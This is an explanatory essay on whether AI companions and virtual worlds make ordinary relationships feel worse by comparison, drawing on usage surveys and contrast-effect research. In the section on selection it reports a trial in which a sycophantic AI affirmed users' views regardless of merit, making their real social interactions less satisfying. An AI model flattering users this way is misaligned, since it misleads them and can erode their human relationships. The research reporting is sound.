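# AI companions and virtual worlds that make ordinary life feel worse by comparison

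## What the concern is and the four ways it could happen

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Virtual worlds offer artificial places and activities, usually through a headset or a screen. The concern about both is that an artificial experience can be so attentive, vivid or easy that ordinary people, places and evenings start to seem worse by comparison.

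Suppose a woman has spent several weeks talking every night to an AI companion. It replies within seconds at any hour, brings up things she told it last Tuesday, and never turns the conversation to itself. On Friday she has dinner with an old friend, who is tired, looks at her phone twice and tells a long story about her landlord. Two months ago she would have enjoyed the evening, but now it feels flat and she goes home early.

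She is invented, but people do report things like this. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults who had, or had once had, a romantic relationship with an AI system. One of them, a man of 19 who used the chatbot Grok, described "placing Grok as the perfect model and comparing it to the imperfect models", by which he meant human beings. Their bad qualities now stood out to him at once. (He counted this as a gain. He thought it made him a better judge of people.)

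Companions and virtual worlds differ in immersion, which is how much a medium fills the senses and attention and shuts out the surroundings. A headset replaces most of what a person sees and hears, while a text chat replaces almost none of it. Text can still hold a person's attention for a long time. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees went from chatting two hours a day to chatting from waking until she fell asleep. The two kinds of product may also merge. *If I Can See You* (2026) studied companions with a visible virtual body. Some participants expected the body to make the comparison with real relationships stronger, and one thought those relationships could afterwards feel "rather flawed compared to it".

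### How many people use AI companions

How common AI companionship appears to be depends a great deal on what the survey asks. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion, while 68% said they had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,026 British adults of all ages, a census-representative sample, taken before a trial of more and less friendly AI models. Over the previous year, the same share, 33%, had turned to AI for company, to socialise or for emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use (68%) was through general-purpose systems, and just 5% had tried a product designed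 for companionship.

Those last two numbers are a good reason to define a companion by its use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites a definition based on capacity instead, under which a companion is a robot or conversational agent with the social skills to keep up a long-term relationship. General assistants may well meet that definition by now, but nobody sells them as companions, and a count of companion apps would miss most of the people who have an AI companion.

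American surveys report different levels of AI companion use because they ask about different things. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classifies 27% of adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". That figure includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months, which was by far the most common qualifying use. A fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adults online. That is close to the 4% of all US adults who use chatbots for companionship in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). More adults, 10%, use them for emotional support or advice, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that this use varies greatly with age.

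Probably a single-digit percentage of adults could be in the position of the woman at dinner, with a companion they go back to night after night. Most users do not seem dazzled, either. Gault reports that in most of the countries Gallup covered, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one, although almost half of the Australian users rated it highly and only 12% of the Polish users did. In the Elon survey, 39% of users agreed that AI understands them better than most people, but only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. If companions do make ordinary company feel worse, they currently do so for a minority.

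### Four routes to the same complaint

The woman's flat evening has at least four possible explanations, and she might describe all of them in the same words.

Her comparison standard, the level of experience against which she judges the present one, may have risen (psychologists also call this the aspiration level). After weeks of instant, undivided attention, it may be higher than anything a tired friend can offer. An evening with the friend then seems worse by comparison, even though the friend is as good company as ever. This is called a contrast effect. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), about Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, describes an "ideal partner effect" of this kind. One woman said that if she could not find someone like him, she might rather not date at all. This could happen even if the companion is neither defective nor manipulative. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*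 (2025) counts the ability to offer healthier relationships than humans can as a harmful trait, because human relationships might then come to seem inferior or needlessly burdensome.

A raised standard may not always be a mistake, though. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had put up with a boyfriend who "would not listen at all", and learned from a chatbot that she could expect a partner to listen. Another came away wanting a partner who would be "a little more obedient", and of the two changes, only this one looks harmful.

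Leaving a virtual world could also cause the problem. Someone who takes off a headset after two hours in a bright, responsive world may feel low, flat or disappointed for a while. Post-immersion dysphoria is a convenient label for this, though not a diagnosis. Some people also feel detached from themselves (depersonalisation) or feel that their surroundings are unreal (derealisation). Dinner with a friend can then seem dull because everything does, even if the person never compares the friend with anything in the virtual world. There is little evidence on whether text companions have a similar effect. In the Elon survey, 15% of users said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality, but they could have meant that it had convinced them of something false, which is a different problem.

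Ordinary life may also feel worse because a person misses her AI companion. A parasocial attachment is an emotional bond with a figure that cannot return it as a person would. The term was first used for the one-way bonds that audiences form with media figures (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Amplifier Effect*). Unlike a media figure, a companion answers back and picks up where the last conversation ended, so the one-sidedness is much easier to forget. Once the bond exists, being without the companion hurts. A 20-year-old student in Chen and Hiniker's interviews stopped talking to her companion and found that she had nobody to tell when she ate something good. "It feels like taking drugs", she said of trying to live without him. Seven of the 16 interviewees broke up with their companions at some point, and five of the seven went back. A person in this state will be poor company at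 dinner with a friend, however interesting the friend is.

The last explanation is displacement, in which the AI system or virtual world takes up time or effort that would have gone to other people and activities. On the nights the woman spent with her companion, she did not ring her friend. She is right that their evening together is worse than it used to be, because they now have less to talk about and the friend is a little hurt. One interviewee gave up video games and calls with friends so that she could text her companion until she fell asleep. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people.

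### Why it matters which route it is

It is seldom clear which of the four ways a real complaint describes. A 23-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". The cause could be comparison, attachment, or simply that she had already done her talking for the day. More interviews would not necessarily settle it. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which collected users' accounts from Reddit communities, acknowledges that such accounts cannot establish whether companions improve well-being, deepen isolation, displace human relationships or create dependency.

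Other data could distinguish between the explanations, because each predicts different results. In the dinner example, we could ask the friend how it went. If only the woman's standard has changed, the friend enjoyed herself as much as she usually does. If weeks of neglect have weakened the friendship, the friend has noticed too, and a diary of the woman's evenings would show how she spent that time.

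Timing also helps tell these apart. An after-effect should be strongest soon after she logs off and then fade, and it should dull a crossword or a sunset about as much as a conversation. A raised standard should lower her opinion only of things the companion does well, such as replying patiently, and not of things it cannot do, such as playing tennis. Missing the companion depends on its absence, so that feeling should rise sharply when the app fails or an update changes the companion's manner, and ease when the old companion returns.

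The remedies differ just as much. To reduce comparison, a designer might make the companion less relentlessly affirming. Shorter sessions or a gentler exit could help with after-effects, but would do nothing for someone whose friends have stopped calling. Some remedies for one problem make another worse. Deleting the app frees up the evenings of someone who was losing them to it, but harms someone who is attached to the companion. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, a 20-year-old man whose friends disapproved, stopped out of shame but soon returned because stopping "feels lonely".

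### People whose lives were unsatisfying already

Companion users may report worse social lives than other people even if the companion has changed nothing, because people with weak friendships or dull evenings have more reason to look for one. Researchers call this selection. All four explanations assume instead that the companion came before the dissatisfaction.

Some people may turn to AI companions because they are already lonely or unhappy. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led to the AI use, the AI use had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Many of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees describe loneliness as the starting point. One turned to her companion when her boyfriend wanted to break up with her. If she had then said that evenings with him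 compared badly, the main cause would probably have been the troubled relationship rather than the chatbot.

Following the same people over time shows more clearly which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, as selection predicts. The evidence for the opposite direction was less clear. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but no significant decline on a broader and steadier measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their results are compatible with a loop in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots, which then make the loneliness somewhat worse.

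In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants who started with poorer social health wanted more AI companionship in future, but found the conversations less engaging than others did. Greater enjoyment therefore does not seem to be what draws lonelier people to AI companions.

A randomised trial is the surest way to remove selection, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Each group then has roughly the same mix of lonely and sociable people, so any later difference too large to be luck comes from the treatment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed their personal affairs with a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views and reasoning whether or not this was warranted, and others with a neutral one. Two more groups had a challenging AI or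 no AI. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

Whether a difference of 0.19 points is large depends on how much individual scores vary. The effect size d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual scores. Here the spread was a little under one point, so d is 0.20, which is conventionally considered small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

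Selection is unlikely to explain this small result, since participants were assigned to groups at random. Displacement does not fit either, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in the time the two groups spent with other people (d = -0.03). Participants saw their friends and families about as much as before but thought somewhat less of that time, as we would expect if their standard of comparison had risen.

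## How a better experience can lower the value of an ordinary one

A grey square looks darker against white than against black. Judgements of how good something is can shift in the same way. *Changing the Tune* lists experiments in which people's ratings of music, tastes, paintings and pictures of birds depended on what else they had heard, tasted or seen. A patient AI companion could plausibly make a tired friend seem dull, but only if it raised some standard that the person then applied to the friend. Theories of judgement differ on how this works, and some imply that it often will not happen.

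### Expecting more and aspiring to more

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people compare so much if comparing makes them unhappy. They simulated agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards, an approach called reinforcement learning. After each action, the agent scores the result with this formula:

f = w1·r + w2·(r − Q) + w3·(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward, and Q is what the agent has learned to expect from that action. The aspiration level, ρ (rho), is the same for every action. The weights w1, w2 and w3 determine how much each part counts. Dubey and colleagues treat f as the agent's happiness at that moment, though they acknowledge this is simplistic.

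Suppose that for the woman in the dinner example w1 is 0.4 and the other two weights are 0.3 each.

| | r | Q | ρ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with her friend, before the companion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| First companion session | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Companion session some weeks later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Dinner with her friend, some weeks later | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1.1 |

At first, dinner with her friend is as good as she expects and aspires to, so only the reward counts and dinner scores 2.0 (0.4 × 5). The first companion session beats both standards by 3 points, so it earns 0.9 for each on top of a base of 3.2, for a total of 5.0. A few weeks later she expects and aspires to sessions that good, so they score only 3.2. Her friend hasn't changed, and she still expects a 5 from dinner. But she now aspires to an 8, so dinner loses 0.9 and scores 1.1, a little over half of what it used to.

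In the paper, the designer of the simulation sets ρ, and the agent's experience never changes it. The example extends the paper, for illustration, by letting a companion raise ρ. It also simplifies Q, which the paper's agents learn from f and not directly from r. If the woman learned Q that way and ignored future rewards, she would gradually expect less of dinner, which would restore nearly a quarter of the lost 0.9.

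The table shows two processes that are easy to confuse. One is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of good and bad changes to lose their effect on happiness. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* traces the idea to Brickman and Campbell, who in 1971 compared it to the way we stop noticing a perfume. Adaptation makes the companion less enjoyable without making time with the friend any worse. If Q for companion sessions had risen to 8 and ρ had stayed at 5, dinner would still score 2.0. People do not always adapt fully. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that marriage and unemployment can change well-being permanently.

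The other process is the rise in ρ, and only this one makes dinner worse. (It may make her rate dinner lower without making it feel any worse, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure the harm.)

Because ρ applies to every experience, a higher ρ takes 0.9 off the companion session as well. Once she is used to the companion, a session scores 2.1 points higher than dinner whether ρ is 5 or 8. So a higher aspiration level would explain why she enjoys dinner less, but not why she would choose the companion over her friend. It would also take 0.9 off a game of tennis, which the companion cannot play. A more realistic model would probably need separate aspiration levels for different kinds of experience.

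### What dissatisfaction is good for

Comparison helped the simulated agents collect more points. In one experiment, Dubey and colleagues put them on a grid of 49 squares, with food worth 1 point on one square and nothing on most of the others. Over 2,500 steps, agents that scored themselves only against an aspiration level collected an average of 2,097 points, compared with 1,322 for agents that scored themselves on the reward alone.

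A row of four squares with food at the far end shows why. An agent with no aspiration level gets 0 from each empty square, so it values the squares it has tried the same as new ones and wanders. With an aspiration level (ρ) of 0.95, it gets −0.95 from each empty square. Untried squares still have a value of 0, so the agent moves on to them and soon finds the food.

Agents with these comparisons built in learned faster but were less happy. In another simulation, agents chose among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. Those that raised ρ a little at every step earned the most, but their happiness scores kept falling. Dubey and colleagues liken this to a split between wanting and liking, in which the drive to seek an experience no longer matches the pleasure it gives. When the ten options were almost equally good, comparison made the agents dissatisfied without helping them choose better.

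Agents also did badly when their aspiration level, ρ, was too high. On a larger grid with rarer food, some developed what looks like an aversion to eating. In a simplified version of that grid, food sent the agent back to a starting square that it valued very low after many disappointing visits. One agent next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Lowering ρ by 10% halfway through the agent's life improved its performance considerably. A very low ρ also worked badly, because an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 is satisfied with empty squares and will probably never find the food.

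Dubey and colleagues warn against generalising too freely from these simulations to real life, but their work suggests that a raised standard is worth having when it can be met. Dissatisfaction with a boyfriend who never listens might lead a woman to look for one who does. But if her standard is instant attention at three in the morning, no human being will meet it, however long she searches.

### How one excellent evening stretches the scale

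The psychologist Allen Parducci did without a single aspiration level. In his range-frequency theory, which Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, sets out briefly, people judge an experience by its place among all the similar experiences that form its context:

J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

J is the judgement, from 0 to 1. R is how far up the experience lies between the worst and the best, and F is the share of the other experiences that are worse. The weight w is often set at 0.5, so that R and F count equally.

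If a person has nine evenings worth 1 through 9, the one worth 5 is halfway up the range and better than four of the other eight, so its J is 0.5. If the person then has three evenings with a companion, each worth 13, the evening worth 5 is only a third of the way up the new range and better than four of the other eleven, so its J falls to 0.35. On a seven-point scale, that is a drop from 4.0 to about 3.1.

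A single companion evening would have caused most of this drop by stretching the range, which brings J down to 0.39. After thirty, J would be 0.22, because the middling evening would then rank below nearly everything else she does. The effect of the other twenty-nine depends on how much people judge by rank, which researchers still dispute in the case of pay. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that earlier studies that cast doubt on the effect of rank did not test it properly.

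Ordinary evenings would also seem more alike. Before the companion, an evening worth 6 scores 0.25 more than one worth 4, but after three companion evenings it scores only 0.17 more. *Categorization reduces the effect of context*, by Zellner, Mattingly and Parker, describes a similar effect in experiments, where people's preferences among moderately pleasant things grew weaker after they had seen things they liked better. Someone in this position might enjoy her friends less and also care less which of them she saw.

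By Parducci's formula, adding one companion evening to the nine ordinary ones lowers her average judgement of all her evenings from 0.50 to 0.45. Adding thirty raises it to 0.67, because most of her evenings are then near the top of the range. Parducci (1968) accordingly proposed in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* that happiness is a negatively skewed distribution, with most experiences near the top and only a few far below. If he is right, a woman who talks to her companion every night could be happier on average and still find her friends duller than before.

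Parducci tested the theory by having people turn over cards, receive the amount on each one and rate how satisfying it was. One group's prizes ranged from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top of that range. The other group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. Both groups won an average of 14 cents a card, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 out of 7 and the second's was 3.4. The formula had predicted 4.5 and 3.5. Parducci also calculated that if half of the first group's 21-cent prizes became 30-cent prizes, the group would win more money but its average satisfaction would fall to 4.0.

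People seem to be bad at predicting this effect. Parducci (2011), in *Utility versus pleasure*, describes a computer game in which players choose where an imaginary salesman works and earn points for his pleasure, calculated from the theory. The richer neighbourhoods offer less pleasure, because most days there fall far short of the best days. The longer people played, the more often they chose those neighbourhoods, and the fewer points they earned. Parducci explains this partly by timing, because a new best experience pleases people at once but makes lesser experiences disappointing only later. A new user of an AI companion would face the same delay between the pleasure and the disappointment.

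In *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, Tripp and Brown (2016) repeated the card experiment and got a similar result, with average ratings of 4.49 and 3.77. When they analyzed each person's ratings separately, range-frequency theory best fit 21 of the 37 people, while eight seemed to judge by range alone and eight by rank alone. But the two groups did not differ when asked at the end how satisfied they were with their reward overall. In a second experiment, participants did not rate each payment, and their final ratings did differ in the direction the theory predicts. So the effect appears to be real, but whether it shows up in overall ratings may depend on how researchers ask.

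### Animals that had known something better

Animal experiments allow a stricter test because the experimenter controls everything the animal has had before. In a classic study, Crespi trained rats to run along a runway for food, then cut the amount. The rats then ran more slowly than rats that had received the small amount all along. Riemer, Thompson and Burman (2018), in *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, call this successive negative contrast and note that other researchers have found it in species including mice, sheep, starlings and bees. The second group of rats is essential because any animal might run more slowly for less food, but only a contrast effect would make it run more slowly than one that had never had more.

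Sugar water gives a similar result. In *Chlordiazepoxide and the determinants of negative contrast*, Flaherty, Grigson and Rowan (1986) gave rats a 32% sugar solution for five minutes a day over ten days, then switched them to a 4% solution. They licked far less of it than rats that had only ever had the 4% solution. The difference in such experiments is usually greatest on the first day after the switch and gone by the fourth or fifth.

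It isn't clear whether the weaker solution becomes less pleasant to the rats. They may be upset by the change, and Flaherty and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a stress hormone rose in rats after a similar switch, though on the second day and not the first. Perhaps rats notice the change and search for the missing sugar, then become stressed when they can't find it. Or the animals may be searching without being upset at all. When Riemer and colleagues gave 18 pet dogs a less appealing food than before, the dogs switched between feeding boards more often than usual but ate just as much.

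Mice lick in longer bursts when a solution is sweeter, so the length of the bursts is a more direct clue to pleasure. Austen and Sanderson (2016), in *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning*, trained eight mice to drink 32% sugar water in one setting and 4% in another. One setting was dark and quiet, and the other had a light and a clicking sound. Then the mice got 4% in both. They licked in shorter bursts in the setting where they had been given the sweeter drink, but only for the first two minutes, and they drank about as much there as in the other setting. If people are similar, the woman might enjoy her friend's company less in the armchair where she usually talks to her AI companion than in a restaurant.

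These animals lost the better reward, and within days the poorer one was enough for them again. But she goes home to her companion after dinner, so her memory of the better experience is never more than a day old. That could keep the contrast going indefinitely, although she might also get used to moving between the two. We can't tell which from experiments that switch an animal to the poorer reward once and leave it there.

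### When there should be no contrast

People may not compare an AI companion with a friend if they see the two as different kinds of thing. In *Compared to what?*, Zellner, Rohm and Bassetti (2003) had people rate moderately good examples of drinks and birds after very good ones. The very good ones lowered the later ratings much less when the experimenters said that the two sets belonged to different categories. In *Beauty Beyond Compare*, Cogan, Parker and Zellner (2013) found that this contrast effect disappeared when the two sets were extremely different, but returned when they told people to think of both as one category.

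Expertise affects how people divide things into categories. Rota and Zellner's *The categorization effect in hedonic contrast* reports that both experts and novices liked plain orchids less after seeing beautiful ones. But experts see separate categories where novices see only one, and this can protect them from a contrast effect that novices show.

By this reasoning, a companion is unlikely to make human relationships feel worse to a user who thinks of it as a clever app, and more likely to do so to one who thinks of it as a boyfriend. The young man who called Grok the perfect model and human beings imperfect ones had clearly put Grok and people in the same category. Features that make a companion seem more human, such as a face, a voice or a life story, might therefore strengthen contrast even if they don't improve the conversations. Still, a user who thinks of a companion as a different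 kind of thing from a friend could compare the two on how fast they reply.

A good experience can also raise the value of what comes near it, an effect called assimilation, which is the opposite of contrast. Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997), in *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings*, studied how people judge new products and proposed that assimilation happens spontaneously as people take in information about the product. Austen and Sanderson saw something comparable in mice, using the same pair of sugar solutions that can produce contrast. The mice drank more of a 4% solution if its flavour had previously come with a 32% solution than if the flavour had only ever come with 4%. Similarly, a woman who had just had a warm talk with her AI companion about a friend might feel fonder of that friend when they met for dinner.

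The standard may also fade with time. Contrast depends on memory, and Flaherty and colleagues cite several experiments in which contrast was weaker the longer the animals waited between the last good reward and the first poor one. In the worked example, if ρ fell back from 8 to 6.5, dinner would recover half of what it had lost. A week without the companion should therefore make dinner better if comparison is the problem, but worse if she is missing the companion.

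## What experiments on travel, nature and erotica show about comparison

Psychologists have looked for contrast effects in people's holidays, conversations and love lives, as well as in rats drinking sugar water. The studies of people are closer to the example of the woman at dinner with her friend, but their results are much less consistent.

### Travel and spectacular scenery

Quoidbach, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Abundance*, tested the idea that people who have had many good experiences savour simple ones less. They defined savouring a trip as looking forward to it, paying attention during it and enjoying thinking about it afterwards. They asked 415 French-speaking adults which of 50 popular countries they had visited. Each person then named an ordinary destination and an extraordinary one that they would like to see, and said how much they would savour a free trip to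 each. The more countries people had visited, the less they expected to savour the ordinary trip, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.17), and travel history accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the answers. For the extraordinary trip, the correlation was −0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

Well-travelled people differ from others in many ways, so the next experiment manipulated people's sense of how much they had travelled. Two research assistants stood at the entrance to the Old North Church in Boston, a pleasant but unspectacular landmark, and offered 80 American visitors a free soda for filling in a short survey. Some visitors got a list of 12 places such as New York and Las Vegas, and had been to 7.7 of them on average. Others got a list with places like Tokyo and Bruges, and had been to an average of 1.6. Visitors collected the soda on their way out, so the researchers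 could tell how long they had stayed. The first group stayed for 7.1 minutes and the second for 10.1.

The effect size was 0.50, but with so few visitors the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.96. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 277 visitors, and the people who had just ticked off many places again stayed about 30% less time. This time, half of the visitors saw the same lists but had to say whether they knew of any sports teams from each city. Among them the difference went the other way, so just reading the city names can't explain the result.

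This resembles a contrast effect, although none of the participants had just seen a better church. Quoidbach and colleagues attribute it to a sense of abundance, in which people who feel they have had plenty of something make less effort to get the most out of it. They suspect that direct comparison matters mainly when two experiences are alike, as when someone goes from a five-star Mexican resort to a three-star one. An earlier paper, *Money Giveth, Money Taketh Away*, found a similar pattern with wealth. Richer working adults reported savouring things less, and a mere reminder of wealth also reduced savouring. Wealth isn't a better version of any particular pleasure, so abundance seems a more natural explanation than comparison there too.

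If abundance is the problem with AI companions, a woman who can have a good conversation at any hour might stop making an effort with a friend, even if she still thinks the friend is better company. Limiting her time with the companion might then help her more than making it less charming.

Leaving a church three minutes early may not be a harm. Quoidbach and colleagues point out that someone who often travels to exotic cities for work may do well to explore them less and keep in touch with her family more. Still, time spent is a useful measure because it shows a change in what people do. A person who rates dinner 5 instead of 7 may only be using the scale differently.

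Spectacular scenery on a screen is closer to the worry about virtual worlds, because the artificial experience is better than the real one. Levi and Kocher (1999) linked spectacular nature in the media with lower regard for local natural areas. But lower regard may not mean less enjoyment. Someone who watches a lot of films about Yosemite might enjoy the wood behind her house as much as ever but think it less worth protecting. Researchers could investigate this with the method from the Boston church, showing some walkers a film of magnificent mountains and others a film about something else, then timing how long each group stayed in a local wood.

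### The one who saw the better video

A better experience can also spoil what follows by setting a person apart from others. In *The Unforeseen Costs of Extraordinary Experience*, Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson (2014) brought 68 people to a laboratory in groups of four. One person in each group watched a highly rated video of a street magician, while the other three watched a lower-rated, low-budget animation. Everyone knew who was watching which video. The four then talked together for five minutes about anything they liked.

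After the conversation, the people who had seen the magician felt worse than the rest. Big Think's *Study* gives their average mood as 53 on a 100-point scale, compared with 64 for the others. They also felt much more excluded from the conversation (about 80 out of 100, compared with 51), and a statistical analysis suggested that this was why their mood was lower. So the magician doesn't seem to have made the conversation dull by comparison. The conversation really did go worse for them, or at least they thought so. (They answered both sets of questions afterwards, so a low mood might have coloured their memory of it.)

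The lucky viewer was also the only person at the table who had seen that video, and being different may have mattered more than having had the better experience. *The Novelty Penalty* reports that listeners enjoyed stories about experiences they had had themselves much more than stories about unfamiliar ones. People leave out details when they talk, and listeners who know the subject can fill them in. A woman telling her friend about last night's conversation with an AI companion would face this difficulty, because nobody else was there. A virtual world they had visited together would give them something to talk about.

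People whom Cooney and colleagues asked to imagine taking part correctly predicted that the better video would be more enjoyable, but wrongly expected its viewer to still feel better than the rest after the conversation. They also expected that person to talk more and not to feel left out, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Share Our "Epic" Moments May Leave Us Feeling Left Out*.

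It is hard to know how far this result extends. According to Big Think, it probably wouldn't apply to something truly remarkable, since a person just back from orbit would probably get plenty of questions. The participants also had only five minutes in a laboratory to find something else in common, while old friends already have a lot in common.

### Centrefolds and partners

Research on erotica is probably the closest older parallel to the worry about AI companions, because the ordinary thing that might suffer is a relationship. It began with a 1977 study, recounted in Slate, in which the psychologist Douglas Kenrick had male students rate a photograph of an average-looking woman they didn't know. Students who had just watched an episode of the television series *Charlie's Angels* rated her as less attractive than the other students did.

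Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg (1989) then tested whether the same thing happens to people's opinions of their own partners. They told participants that the study was about controversial art, and showed them either 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex or 16 abstract pictures. Men who had seen the centrefolds said they were less attracted to their partners and loved them less. Women showed no such effect. Kenrick explained that the pictures made men think they had more and better options, which is close to saying their aspiration level had risen.

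Lehmiller (2016) points out in *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* that the finding got into textbooks even though the study had only 30 men. With 15 men in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.75 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the study could have detected it only if chance had made it look almost four times as large.

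Balzarini and colleagues (2017) wanted to reproduce the result so that they could build on it. They took Kenrick's advice on the procedure, preregistered their plans and ran three online studies, each with at least 120 men. Seeing the centrefolds made no detectable difference to how attractive the men found their partners or how much they loved them.

Kenrick called this "one of the cleaner, nicer nonreplications", but told Slate that it could have happened even if the original finding was true. Some participants may have been sitting in cafés and trying not to react. Or pornography may have become so common that men in general already felt less for their partners, and another 16 pictures could not lower those feelings further. If that is right, contrast from AI companions will become harder to study as more people use them, because fewer people will be left whose standards have not already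 risen. But this kind of explanation could be used to dismiss almost any negative result. Researchers could test this one by recruiting men who rarely see pornography.

The three studies included about 360 men in total. They are strong evidence against an effect as large as the one Kenrick reported, but weaker evidence against a small one. If the true effect were 0.20, as Ibrahim and colleagues found for sycophantic AI, a sample of about 360 would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

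McLean (2025), in *Shiver Me Timbers!*, used film instead of still pictures. She had 144 adults in relationships watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, a pirate action film (*Pirates of the Caribbean*) or an animated pirate comedy. They then rated their partner's attractiveness to them, attractiveness to others and desirability as a date, for a total score between 3 and 27. Heterosexual men who had watched the pornographic film gave their partners an average of 16.9, compared with 21.75 after the action film and 22.39 after the comedy, according to *Pirate Porn Study Finds No Difference in Sexual Attitudes After Seeing X-Rated Video* (Brown, 2025).

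That is a big drop, and half an hour of film may well hold attention better than 16 pictures. But the whole sample included only about 47 men, so each group had about as few heterosexual men as Kenrick's. McLean had also predicted that the film would not lower people's opinions of their partners. She measured so many other outcomes that some differences will appear by chance. Her finding that people were less avoidant in their attachments after *Pirates of the Caribbean* than after either of the other films may be one of them. In *Do Straight Men Ruin Everything?*, a conference poster that appears to come from the same project, Limke-McLean (2023) describes adding participants after a pilot analysis. This also makes chance findings more likely, unless the statistics allow for it.

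Brown suggests that the men may have been reacting to attractive women rather than to pornography, so a swimsuit magazine might have had the same effect. That matters to people who want to restrict pornography, but the effect would still be contrast. A bigger problem for the contrast explanation is that two of the three questions were about how other people see the partner, so a man could lower his answers to both without loving her any less.

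Surveys cover longer periods than experiments, but it is hard to isolate the effect of comparison in them. Slate describes work by the sociologist Sam Perry using interviews with more than 1,000 Americans in 2006 and again in 2012. People who viewed more pornography at the start tended to rate their marriages lower six years later, even after Perry accounted for how good the marriages had been in 2006. Comparison could explain this, but so could shame or arguments with a spouse who disapproved.

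Another survey, of 1,291 unmarried people, gives some reason to prefer the second kind of explanation. Those who never viewed sexual material reported slightly better relationships than those who did, but the differences mostly disappeared among people who viewed it with their partners. If comparison were the main problem, watching together should not help much, because the actors are equally attractive either way. But couples who watch together may have been happier already. An AI companion that a woman hides from her boyfriend could likewise damage the relationship without making him seem worse by comparison.

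### Chocolate, sardines and potato chips

Contrast may be less common than people expect because comparing takes attention. Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) argue in *Consuming experience* that a person has to keep two things in mind to compare them, and that an absorbing experience leaves little attention for the alternative. Imagining an experience takes less attention, so people predicting their feelings compare freely and wrongly assume they will do the same during the experience itself.

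Morewedge and colleagues tested this on Harvard students in five experiments. Some students ate potato chips and others imagined eating them, and all marked their enjoyment on a line 143 millimetres long. The comparison food was always either better or worse than the chips, usually chocolate or sardines. The table shows how much higher students rated the chips when the other food was worse than when it was better. A positive number is in the direction of contrast.

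| Comparison food | Imagined eating chips | Ate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or sardines, eaten before the chips | 41 | −3 |
| Chocolate or sardines, eaten after the chips | 53 | 12 |
| Better or worse foods in the corner of the room | 34 | −10 |
| Chocolate or sardines, eaten before the chips (repeat) | 27 | −2 |
| Better or worse potato chips, eaten before the chips | 3 | 24 |
| Chocolate or sardines on the table, one chip every 15 seconds | 37 | −11 |
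| Chocolate or sardines on the table, one chip every 45 seconds | 26 | 32 |

Among the students who ate the chips, only two differences, the 24 and the 32, were statistically significant. Contrast appeared when the other food was also potato chips, which made comparison easy, and when the students had to wait 45 seconds for each chip, which gave them plenty of time to think about chocolate. Students who only imagined eating expected contrast in every case except between two kinds of chips, even though it did occur there.

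Each group had only about 8 to 15 students, so no single result near zero proves much. But the five non-significant differences among the eaters go in both directions and average close to zero. Food could also be a special case. Morewedge and colleagues accept that eating may take up more attention than being satisfied with an income does, and that people may compare salaries or houses more than snacks.

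These results also weaken one of the travel findings. Quoidbach and colleagues' French-speaking participants predicted how much they would savour a trip, and people tend to overestimate how much comparison will affect them. This criticism does not apply to the visitors to the Boston church, because they were there at the time.

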